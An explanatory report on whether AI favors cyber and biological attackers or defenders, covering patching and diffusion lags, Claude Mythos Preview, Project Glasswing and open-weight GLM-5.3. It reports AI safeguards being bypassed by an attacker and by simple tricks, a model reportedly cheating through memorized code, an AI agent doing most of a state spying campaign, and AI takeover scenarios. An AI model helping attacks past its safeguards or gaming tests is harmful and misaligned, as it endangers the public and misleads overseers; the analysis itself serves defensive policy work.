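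Biological defense fails the same test if every possible pathogen counts as a separate point, but it looks better if the points are the routes by which diseases spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists measures that work without knowing the pathogen in advance, including cleaner indoor air and drugs that work against many viruses. These measures don't have to be perfect. If each infected person would infect three others, cutting transmission by more than two-thirds makes the outbreak shrink. So a city that blocks 80% of infections could be safe from an epidemic, unlike a computer network, which may be completely exposed by one open flaw. However, protecting a whole city this way would take years of construction and a lot of money, and a disease that spreads more easily would need stronger measures.

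### Whether AI favors attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claim that AI often favors attack, both in biology and against critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. In biology, they argue, cures take longer to develop than diseases take to spread. Infrastructure is vulnerable mostly because operators can't stop their machines to update them, or because they rely on software whose maker has gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can hold up better. Replacing old systems would therefore weaken their claim about infrastructure but not their claim about biology.

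Bengio and colleagues are more cautious and consider it uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in computer security, because both can use the same ability to find flaws. Defenders face an extra obstacle because a hospital or power company, unlike a criminal, needs to know that an AI tool is reliable before installing it. In biology, they found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the risk, partly because an attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult laboratory work. AI has become much more capable since they published in February 2026, but an attacker with better advice would still need a laboratory.

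The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to help attackers in the near term and possibly defenders in the long term. Attackers also gain first in the 100-flaw model, but because neither side has found most of the flaws. The National Academies expect them to gain first because attackers' work is easier to speed up. Attackers can compress several steps into one, while defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and avoid breaking the systems they are repairing. Defenders therefore won't pull ahead automatically once the tools are good enough.

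### When a preemptive act would be necessary

One argument is that someone must stop rivals before they build a dangerous AI, rather than defend against it afterward. In its strictest form, this argument requires that attack beats defense, that intelligence matters more than material strength, and that starting an attack takes few resources. A looser form requires the last condition and either of the other two.

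Supporters of the claim that attack beats defense don't have to show that it does so everywhere, because the attacker chooses the method. A powerful AI could ignore ten well-defended routes and use an eleventh. New technology may also keep opening new routes, so defenses that are sufficient this year may be inadequate next year.

Past conflicts are some reassurance against this. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine but still failed to overrun it, and Lohn notes that cyberattacks played a fairly limited role in that invasion. German submarines did enormous damage to shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost the war. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense Defense Balance* compares fears of a badly upset balance to predictions that declining oil production would bring down civilization. Oil prices rose, but civilization didn't collapse. By analogy, growing damage from attacks should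 lead people to spend more on defense.

That adjustment takes time, and it doesn't help if the first successful attack is a global catastrophe. Most historical attackers also wanted to keep the land and people they conquered, which is much harder than destroying them. Nuclear weapons show that attack can have an overwhelming advantage for decades. The world has survived this largely because governments fear retaliation, but the threat of retaliation may not deter a terrorist or an AI that has no cities to lose.

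How much intelligence can make up for missing resources varies from one contest to another. A grandmaster can start a chess game without a queen and still beat a beginner, but no amount of cleverness lets one person win a tug-of-war against twenty. A simple way to express this is

strength = resources × capability^*k*

where a larger *k* means that intelligence matters more. Suppose everyone else has 100 times the leader's resources. If *k* is 1, the leader's AI has to be 100 times as capable to match them. If *k* is 4, being about 3.2 times as capable is enough. In the earlier example, a six-month lead gave a ratio of 1.4 when progress was slow, which is too little in both cases, and 64 when it was very fast, which is enough only when *k* is 4.

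Nobody has measured *k* for a conflict between advanced AIs, and it probably differs between hacking a network and fighting over a factory. If *k* is low, many weaker but trustworthy AIs with most of the world's chips, factories and money could contain a smarter one. The smarter AI might still acquire resources by trading or selling better products, but that would take time, and people might notice.

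The difficulty of building a weapon matters because governments can police weapons that are hard to build. Nuclear weapons are extremely hard to defend against, but they require scarce materials and large facilities, and only about nine states have them. If anyone could build one from household materials, a ban would not work. Biological weapons fall between these two cases, and the barriers that Bengio and colleagues describe are evidence that building one is not yet easy for a beginner.

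If all three premises are true, they show that someone has to prevent the dangerous AI from existing, but they don't show that one actor has to do it alone. Training a frontier model currently takes a large data center, which is easier to find than a small laboratory, so an agreement between states could restrict training for as long as that remains true. The case for a unilateral act therefore also needs the premise that states won't agree in time or won't enforce their agreement.

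### The same conditions help rivals

A decisive act is itself an attack, so it is easier when attack has the advantage. But the leader's rivals gain from the same advantage. One can see this by giving each side in the 100-flaw model its own set of 100 flaws and letting it search both its own systems and its rival's equally well:

| Stage | Leader finds | Follower finds | Leader's ways into the follower's systems | Follower's ways into the leader's systems |
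|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 10% | 27 | 7 |
| Middle | 90% | 50% | 45 | 5 |
| Late | 99% | 90% | 10 | 1 |

The leader has the most ways to attack the follower during the middle stage, when the follower still has about five ways to attack the leader. A follower that expects an attack could use one of them first. By the late stage, both sides are much safer, and the leader has lost most of its ways to attack and much of its reason to use them.

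Van Evera (1998) argued in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Pimpale, think a state that fears falling behind in AI may turn to sabotage. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. A leader planning a decisive act would therefore have to defend its own computers during the months of preparation, when defense would be difficult.

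A moderate advantage for attack may be worse than an overwhelming one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense is much stronger, since a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence requires huge arsenals and the wars that still happen are large. When attack has an overwhelming advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and smaller. Such wars would not be much safer if a single one could cause a global catastrophe.

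The leader also needs more successes than a dangerous rival does, because one rogue AI may be enough for a catastrophe, while a decisive act has to stop every dangerous project. If the leader has a 90% chance of stopping each of ten projects, and the chances are independent, it has only a 35% chance of stopping them all. Attack can therefore be easy enough to make rivals dangerous but still too unreliable for a decisive act.

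The reason for a decisive act and the ability to carry it out can also depend on different balances between attack and defense. The danger might come from engineered diseases, where defense is slow, while the act would target data centers, which are large, few and hard to hide. A leader might then be able to shut down its rivals' data centers even though nobody could protect the public from the diseases those rivals might release. If states learned to bury and guard their data centers before cities learned to stop epidemics, the leader would still have a reason to act but would no longer be able to.

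## Whether defenses are adopted before attack abilities spread

Even where defense is cheaper than attack, it protects only the people who have installed it. Once a developer has built the first AI with some dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in widely used software, two delays decide whether defenders are ready in time. The diffusion lag is the time until that ability is widely available, including to attackers. The adoption lag is the time between a defense being available and most of those who need it having installed it. If a defense takes *b* days to develop, the adoption lag is *A* days and the diffusion lag is *D* days, defenders finish in time when

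*b* + *A* < *D*

A gradual process can rely on defense only where most targets adopt defenses before the ability to attack them spreads, or where someone restricts access to that ability until they do. Even then, protecting most targets may not be enough. The world could survive ransomware in a tenth of its hospitals, but perhaps not an attack that needs only one unprotected target.

### A 93-day diffusion lag

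Suppose the diffusion lag is 93 days, which is how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on one index on December 3, 2026. If a fix is ready on the first day and owners apply it to half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* days, the share still exposed when the ability spreads is 2^(−93/*h*).

| Time to fix half of the remaining systems | Still exposed after 93 days |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 12% |
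| 93 days | 50% |
| 365 days | 84% |

These repair rates are illustrative. To cut exposure to 1% in 93 days, owners would have to fix half of the remaining systems every two weeks.

In this model, exposure depends only on the ratio of repair time to diffusion lag, so doubling the lag reduces exposure as much as doubling the speed of repair. For the slowest owners, either change reduces exposure from 84% to 70%. Faster repair also helps against later attack abilities, but someone has to secure the extra delay again for each new one.

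The next ability may arrive soon. If a new generation of AI reveals another batch of flaws every 93 days, the slowest owners will eventually have about five batches' worth of unfixed flaws whenever the newest ability spreads, the middle group will have one, and the fastest will have about an eighth of one.

### Measured patching times

Real repair starts faster than in the middle row of the example and ends much more slowly. The largest set of measurements is in Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, which covers more than a billion records from over 10,000 organizations between 2022 and 2025. Each record is one flaw on one machine. All the flaws are on a US government list of flaws that attackers have already used, so owners had unusually good reasons to fix them. The last column below expresses the 2025 results as halving times, as in the example.

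| Days after a flaw joined the list | Still open | Halving time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68.1% | – |
| 28 | 35.0% | 22 days |
| 91 | 20.6% | 82 days |
| 182 | 13.4% | 147 days |
| 364 | 9.0% | 317 days |

If the attack ability took 93 days to spread, about a fifth of these flaws would still be open by then. About 47 million were still open after a year, but almost none would have been if owners had kept fixing them at the first month's pace.

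The type of machine explains much of the slowdown. Owners took a median of under 14 days to fix flaws on laptops and other personal devices, because those devices mostly update automatically. Fixes to network equipment and application servers often took months, since someone has to schedule an interruption and install the update by hand. For one flaw in Cisco's network software, the median was 232 days.

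Results had been better in 2024, when 14.6% of flaws were still open after 91 days. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), the head of Qualys' research unit attributes the decline to workload. Among flaws that were eventually fixed, the median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days, but the number of records grew 78% in a year. AI that finds flaws faster could therefore lengthen the adoption lag even if nobody works more slowly. Verizon used these data in its yearly report on breaches and suggested that they might show a "speed of light", or upper limit, for patching by people. The quick repair of laptops suggests that the limit comes from manual approval and installation steps, which owners can sometimes remove.

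Qualys sells automated repair, so it benefits from the conclusion that manual repair can't keep up. But its customers pay to look for flaws, and organizations that don't are probably slower. Verizon's figures also got worse. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that organizations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38%, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. This median is much longer than nine days, probably because one neglected machine is enough to keep a flaw from being fully fixed.

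Patching times don't measure everything that matters to security. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches begin with a software flaw, more than with any other entry point, but a company with perfect patching can still lose its passwords to a fraudulent phone call. Most flaws are also harmless in practice. Of the 48,172 disclosed in 2025, Qualys counted only 357 that attackers could exploit remotely, were already exploiting, and had working code for. System owners who concentrate on those can protect themselves far better than the totals suggest, unless AI makes it easy to turn many more flaws into working attacks.

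A head start helps defenders only if they have one and use it. Qualys examined 52 prominent flaws with well-documented histories and found that attackers had exploited half of them before disclosure. In another case, attackers first exploited a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software 71 days after disclosure, but organizations took an average of 242 days to fix it.

### Where repair stalls

To repair a software flaw, someone has to find it, report it, write a fix, test the fix and install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a 2026 analysis from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that discovery may outpace the other steps.

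Reports of software flaws pile up because someone has to check that each one is real. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames such backlogs for the closure of two programs that paid people to report flaws, one run by the developers of cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, and the other by the security company HackerOne.

Writing fixes has become a bigger problem. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argued that it wasn't the bottleneck for most systems, because Google's security researchers had found that developers fixed about 97% of the flaws the researchers reported within the 90-day deadline. But small teams of volunteers maintain much of the open-source code in commercial products. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Aspen Digital, a technology policy program, reports that several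 of these maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down after the project reported more flaws to them than they could fix.

A finished fix may still have to pass through several companies. In 2014, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in a common encryption library that let attackers steal sensitive information from servers. The fix was simple, and operators of ordinary web servers could install it quickly. But owners of industrial controllers and network firewalls had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild its software, test it and send out an update. That took weeks, and no update came if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

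Operators are especially slow to install fixes on the systems that run power grids, water plants and factories. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organizations in which only 15% installed fixes on such systems monthly or more often. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and nearly half worried about stopping operations. If the maker no longer issues fixes, finding vulnerabilities faster only does harm unless the owner can replace the equipment or isolate it from the network.

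Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can study the changed code to find the flaw. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that one of its authors exploited several serious flaws within hours, using the published descriptions, the code's history and Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model that was already old in 2026. IAPS cites data in which the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. The counting method may exaggerate the fall, because a flaw disclosed this year can't yet have taken two years to be exploited. Still, knowledge of a particular flaw can spread in a day, even if the strongest models remain private for months.

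### Organizations that trail in security

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. They contrast these with companies such as Google, which can look for and fix flaws in their own code before releasing it. Many organizations do much less than this. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

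This neglect may have been a reasonable risk. Skilled attackers were scarce and some feared arrest, so a small company could go unnoticed for years. AI increases the risk by reducing the labor and skill each attack needs, and perhaps by making attackers harder to identify. Even if defense costs less than attack, it doesn't protect organizations that spend nothing on it, so Murphy and Stone think the offense–defense balance matters little to these organizations at present.

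The 2017 WannaCry attack, which locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused over $4 billion in losses, used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. That year, the credit reporting company Equifax learned of a critical flaw in March and patched most affected systems within days, but missed one old web application. Attackers entered through it in May, 68 days after the flaw became public, and took records on about 148 million Americans before the company noticed. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete list of the company's systems.

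Murphy and Stone expect many organizations to start spending on defenses only after an attack. If many do so at once, they will compete for the same scarce specialists, and modernizing old systems can take years in any case. So adoption could be slowest when attacks are most frequent.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner proposes treating the time before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when that ability is widely available. It can be longer than the diffusion lag because a good forecast may come before the first capable system.

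If forecasters give 180 days' warning and the diffusion lag is 93 days, the buffer is 273 days. If owners start at once and fix half of the remaining systems every 93 days, 13% will still be exposed when the buffer ends, compared with 50% without the warning. If they fix half every year, 60% will be exposed, compared with 84%. Owners can use the warning to list their machines, replace unsupported equipment and arrange automatic updates, although they can't patch flaws that nobody has found.

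Toner prefers this approach to trying to stop dangerous abilities from ever spreading. A government can monitor the most advanced AI by watching the few developers with enormous data centers. To keep everyone from reaching a fixed level of ability, it has to watch more and more people as that level becomes cheaper to reach. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons need less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land is a suspect. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that controlling nuclear weapons has been extremely costly even with uranium as a bottleneck.

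Toner supports short delays, better forecasts and urgent work on defenses, but acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. Several threats could also arrive together if AI progresses very fast. If faster progress cut the diffusion lag from 93 days to about ten while repair continued at its 2025 pace, more than half of the flaws in the Qualys data would still be open when the ability spread.

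The argument is about people who misuse AI. Toner is less hopeful that societies could adapt in the same way to an AI that tries to take control for itself, because they have no experience with machines more capable than people. For someone who mainly fears that kind of AI, using the buffer well removes only part of the reason for a pivotal act.

### Falling costs and the next ability

An ability eventually spreads even if nobody leaks or publishes a model, because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of these changes. More people can afford to train a model of any given quality (the access effect), and everyone can train a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

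Training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost three-quarters each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could reproduce the leader's model after about 21 months, and one with a hundredth would need about three and a half years. Frontier models may not get cheaper at the same rate. But an attacker who can download an open-weight model only has to wait until one well-funded developer releases a model that is good enough. This is why the diffusion lag can be about three months.

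While an old ability spreads, the leaders use their larger budgets to reach the next one. They may be able to use their newest models to protect people from attackers with older ones, for example by finding flaws before the older models do. This advantage shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling, although the leaders could still run more copies. It may also help little in biology, where a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin that a slightly weaker model designed.

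If the leaders don't notice a dangerous ability at once, the time for preparing defenses is shorter than the diffusion lag. A better model also helps most with the early steps of a repair. It can find a flaw and write the fix in an afternoon, but a water company still has to decide when to stop its pumps to install it.

In biology, defenders may be able to gain time by controlling physical supplies. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders. These measures could keep attackers from carrying out an attack even after the knowledge has spread. Defenders would need the extra time because nobody could install air-cleaning equipment throughout a city in 93 days.

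### Ways to change each delay

Early access to AI lets defenders look for and fix flaws before attackers have similar AI. Its value depends on who gets it. IAPS found that the known participants in Anthropic's Glasswing program were mostly large technology companies. The main manufacturers of industrial control equipment seemed to be left out. Anthropic promised participants $100 million in usage credits, but gave only $4 million to open-source security organizations. IAPS wants a similar program for industrial systems. That would help manufacturers find flaws, though operators would still have to install the fixes.

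Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with trusted users. This lengthens the diffusion lag only as long as no one else releases an equally capable model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, point out that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They also recommend reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread. Organizations can do this with backups and recovery plans, which they can prepare without knowing which flaw an attacker will use.

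Governments can address the adoption lag by funding repairs. Germany has a program that pays people who find flaws in open-source software and the maintainers who fix them, and IAPS proposes something similar for the United States. Murphy and Stone suggest that governments subsidize security audits for small organizations and let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence. But governments can't quickly create experienced security staff by spending more, and a small business may not know about a law that lets its customers sue it. Organizations can start more cheaply by measuring how long they take to install a fix on every machine.

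Redesign can make a whole class of attacks unprofitable, so that defenders no longer have to beat attackers to every flaw. Elze (2026) argues in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* that redesign ended earlier waves of attacks. Computers began to come with firewalls switched on, browsers dropped insecure plugins, and shops adopted chip cards and encrypted payments, which left less card data to steal from the tills. Attackers then moved on to whatever was still exposed, so redesign made attacks harder without stopping them. It is also slow, because factories and hospitals may keep their existing machines for decades, even if developers write safer code today.

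### The objection to restricting models

Aspen Digital argues that the US government has concentrated on restricting models when it should be helping weak organizations defend themselves. Attackers can use open-weight models, and British government testers found that one of these, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, was only four to seven months behind the leading models. Researchers have also reproduced some of Mythos Preview's discoveries by giving older commercial models better tools. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When the AI platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for help, and it had to use GLM-5.2.

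A restriction that really lasts four to seven months can protect many organizations, because most of the repair times that Qualys measured were much shorter. But the restriction doesn't fix anything by itself, so hospitals that don't use the extra months will still be exposed when it ends. It helps least where organizations have equipment that nobody can patch.

Giving everyone the best model wouldn't protect those organizations either. Aspen Digital acknowledges that defenders need people who can judge which of an AI's findings are real, and that without them the tools produce mostly noise. An organization that doesn't know which machines it owns needs someone to list them, and often someone to pay for replacements. That work takes about as long whether the strongest models are public or private, but if they are private, fewer attackers may have them in the meantime.

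## AI in attack and defense since 2023

Since 2023, AI has helped defenders most where one company owns the code, pays people to fix it and can update every copy automatically. It has helped attackers most against volunteer-maintained software and against organizations that are slow to install fixes. Both gains date mainly from 2026, when models became able to find serious flaws and build working attacks without human help. In biology, the evidence that either side has gained much is still weak.

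### From 2023 to 2025

In 2023 and 2024, language models mostly assisted people who already knew how to attack or defend a computer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the models' hacking skills since 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed a little over 10% of apprentice-level tasks (those suited to someone with one to three years' experience) in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In 2025, GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking competitions, ahead of 93% of the human competitors.

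Defenders also made early gains. In October 2024, Google's Big Sleep system found a flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw reached an official release.

The largest public trial of automated defense was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source programs for flaws and wrote fixes without human help. DARPA reported that they found 54 flaws the organizers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote fixes for 11. The average task cost about $152.

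The contest measured whether a machine could find a flaw and write a working fix. Getting a busy maintainer to accept the fix and users to install it turned out to matter more in 2026, and the contest didn't measure how long those steps take.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could also build exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. In Anthropic's tests, it succeeded in building them 72.4% of the time, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS.

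AISI's tests supported the claim that the model was a large advance. It was the first to complete the simulated 32-step network attack that AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A newer version that AISI tested in May completed that attack in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, it also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no model had done before. These networks had no active defenders, so a real company might have stopped the same attacks.

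Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Glasswing was therefore meant to let defenders start work before the diffusion lag ended.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations, many in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, health care and hardware (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)).

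### Repairs to open-source software

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and it publishes a running count of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May 22, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November 2.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
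| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 149 reports a week, while they fixed about 23 flaws a week. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more. It had many more to send, since outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws its models had flagged.

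In May, Anthropic could reasonably attribute the low number of fixes to how new most reports were, but by November it could not. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, maintainers had taken more than five months to fix only about 40% of the flaws reported by that date. Google's security researchers saw 97% fixed within 90 days.

These figures are rough. Anthropic found that many of its reports were duplicates, so some of its November totals were lower than October's (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The count of fixes is also too low because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

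Outsiders have had trouble checking the data. In June, Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and criticized Anthropic for asking people to trust it without details (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). In September, Garrity (2026) compared the company's records and found 421 fixes on the dashboard, while the detailed ledger listed 202 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, but maintainers who rated the same flaws put only 51.3% in those categories. The lead developer of cURL examined five flaws that Mythos had reported and confirmed one as a real vulnerability.

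Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat these comparisons. They make the backlog look less dangerous, since many of the unfixed flaws may be minor. They also help explain its size, since maintainers have to spend time on reports that don't lead to a fix.

In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in their own code, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have fixed by November. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies being able to change their own code directly, while an outsider who finds an open-source flaw has to report it privately and wait for a volunteer to fix it. The companies' flaws may also have been easier to fix.

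In the simple model of a program with 100 flaws, defenders eventually win because they fix each flaw as soon as they find it. Glasswing's experience suggests that this assumption holds fairly well for Mozilla but poorly for much of the open-source code that other companies depend on.

### How quickly other models caught up

OpenAI was the first rival to roughly catch up with Mythos Preview, after about three weeks. On April 30, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview at the time (Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026)). GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on expert-level tasks, with 71.4% to 68.6% (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). OpenAI can't have copied Mythos in three weeks, so the two companies had evidently been approaching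 the same ability independently.

GPT-5.5 was still a closed model, so its owner could monitor and ban users. Developers have no such control over open-weight models. The first of these to raise comparable concerns was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced on August 14, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai considered the model so good at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work with selected partners (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026)). It then released them under a license that lets anyone use the model (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

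Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that models like Mythos Preview had reached attackers. They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But the US government's testers at CAISI also found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the weights also suggests that the model has strong hacking capabilities.

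Other tests give somewhat different lags:

| What testers measured | Open-weight model | How far behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Building complete exploits, counted from April 7 | GLM-5.3 | Almost 5 months |
| Epoch AI's security index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Multistage attacks, tested by the company Irregular | GLM-5.3 | About 8 months |

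The first two rows come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that the gap was six to ten months in most of 2025 and has since narrowed. The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months ago. If they counted back from that date, those closed models date from about the time of the Mythos announcement, and GLM-5.3's lag at release was only four to five months.

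Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that in tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks that required it to choose a route and recover from failures. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was the first closed model to make similar progress. GLM-5.3's result on these attacks is harder to attribute to memorization than some others. When Irregular instead asked it to find flaws planted in open-source code, it drew on code remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs examined. Scores on tests that use known flaws in public code may therefore exaggerate how well it would do on unfamiliar software.

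In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. GLM-5.3's weights were available in less than three months. Anthropic's forecast was about many companies, but a single available model is enough for an attacker. Defenders who got Mythos in April had a little under five months before an open-weight model could build complete exploits. Given the repair times Qualys measured, about 16% of known flaws would still have been open at that point, even if a fix had existed from the first day.

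In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, and it gave only trusted testers access to the model's strongest abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). A model meets that threshold if it can build working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had earlier said only that preliminary tests couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the threshold.

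AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never did. If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind, attackers will be able to download a model with this ability sometime in 2027.

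### From a published fix to an attack

Attackers were getting faster well before AI could build exploits. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. Language models could do very little of the work of exploiting flaws in 2023, so they can't have caused most of the fall.

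Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox fix before users receive the update that contains it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this delay. Working from the published fixes, the model built exploits for six Firefox releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

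This was a controlled test, and nobody has linked it to a real attack. But it suggests that even the best-defended kind of software is at risk. Firefox updates itself, and its developers had just used AI to remove hundreds of flaws. Users still can't protect themselves by updating promptly, because Mozilla publishes the code before there is an update to install. Mozilla can shorten that delay or publish the code later, so this problem is easier to fix than old equipment in a water plant.

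### Criminals and states

A CSIS article from spring 2026 argues that fears of autonomous AI attacks distract from the more urgent problem that AI makes familiar crimes faster and cheaper. People are 4.5 times as likely to click on a fraudulent email if AI wrote it, according to Microsoft. Attacks by groups that use AI rose 89% from 2024 to 2025, but most relied on known methods, and 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malicious software.

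On this account, moderately skilled groups gain most. Beginners can't tell when AI-written code is wrong, and the strongest intelligence services could already do most of what AI offers. Between 2025 and 2026, one capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, but still directed every stage. Claude at first refused to help, but the attacker got around its safeguards and was attacking live systems within 40 minutes.

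CSIS treats a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 as an exception. A Chinese state-sponsored group probably ran the campaign, and an AI agent reportedly did most of the work, from choosing a way in to taking the data.

This is a convincing description of crime up to spring 2026, but it quickly became outdated as a forecast. CSIS noted that Mythos Preview was available only to selected companies, so a gap remained between what AI could do in a laboratory and what attackers had. GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap in August. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese attackers used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country that same month. This is weaker evidence than a documented case, because Booz Allen gives few details and is a defense contractor that wants the United States to spend more on such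 weapons.

In October, security professionals began to speak of "Black October" after a rush of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took this as the moment the risks from AI started to materialize. Incident-response teams were strained, which Lambert saw as a sign that the system was working. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals, with hackers suspected of stealing billions. Lambert warned against reading too much into that, since criminals had robbed cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help.

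A rise in disclosed flaws doesn't show whether AI favors attack or defense, because defenders report flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first. A count of break-ins that would have failed without AI would settle the question, but nobody has one. So far, AI seems to have made attackers faster and more numerous, and it may have let a few states run attacks with less human direction. No known attack has come close to causing a global catastrophe.

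### Models under test that entered real systems

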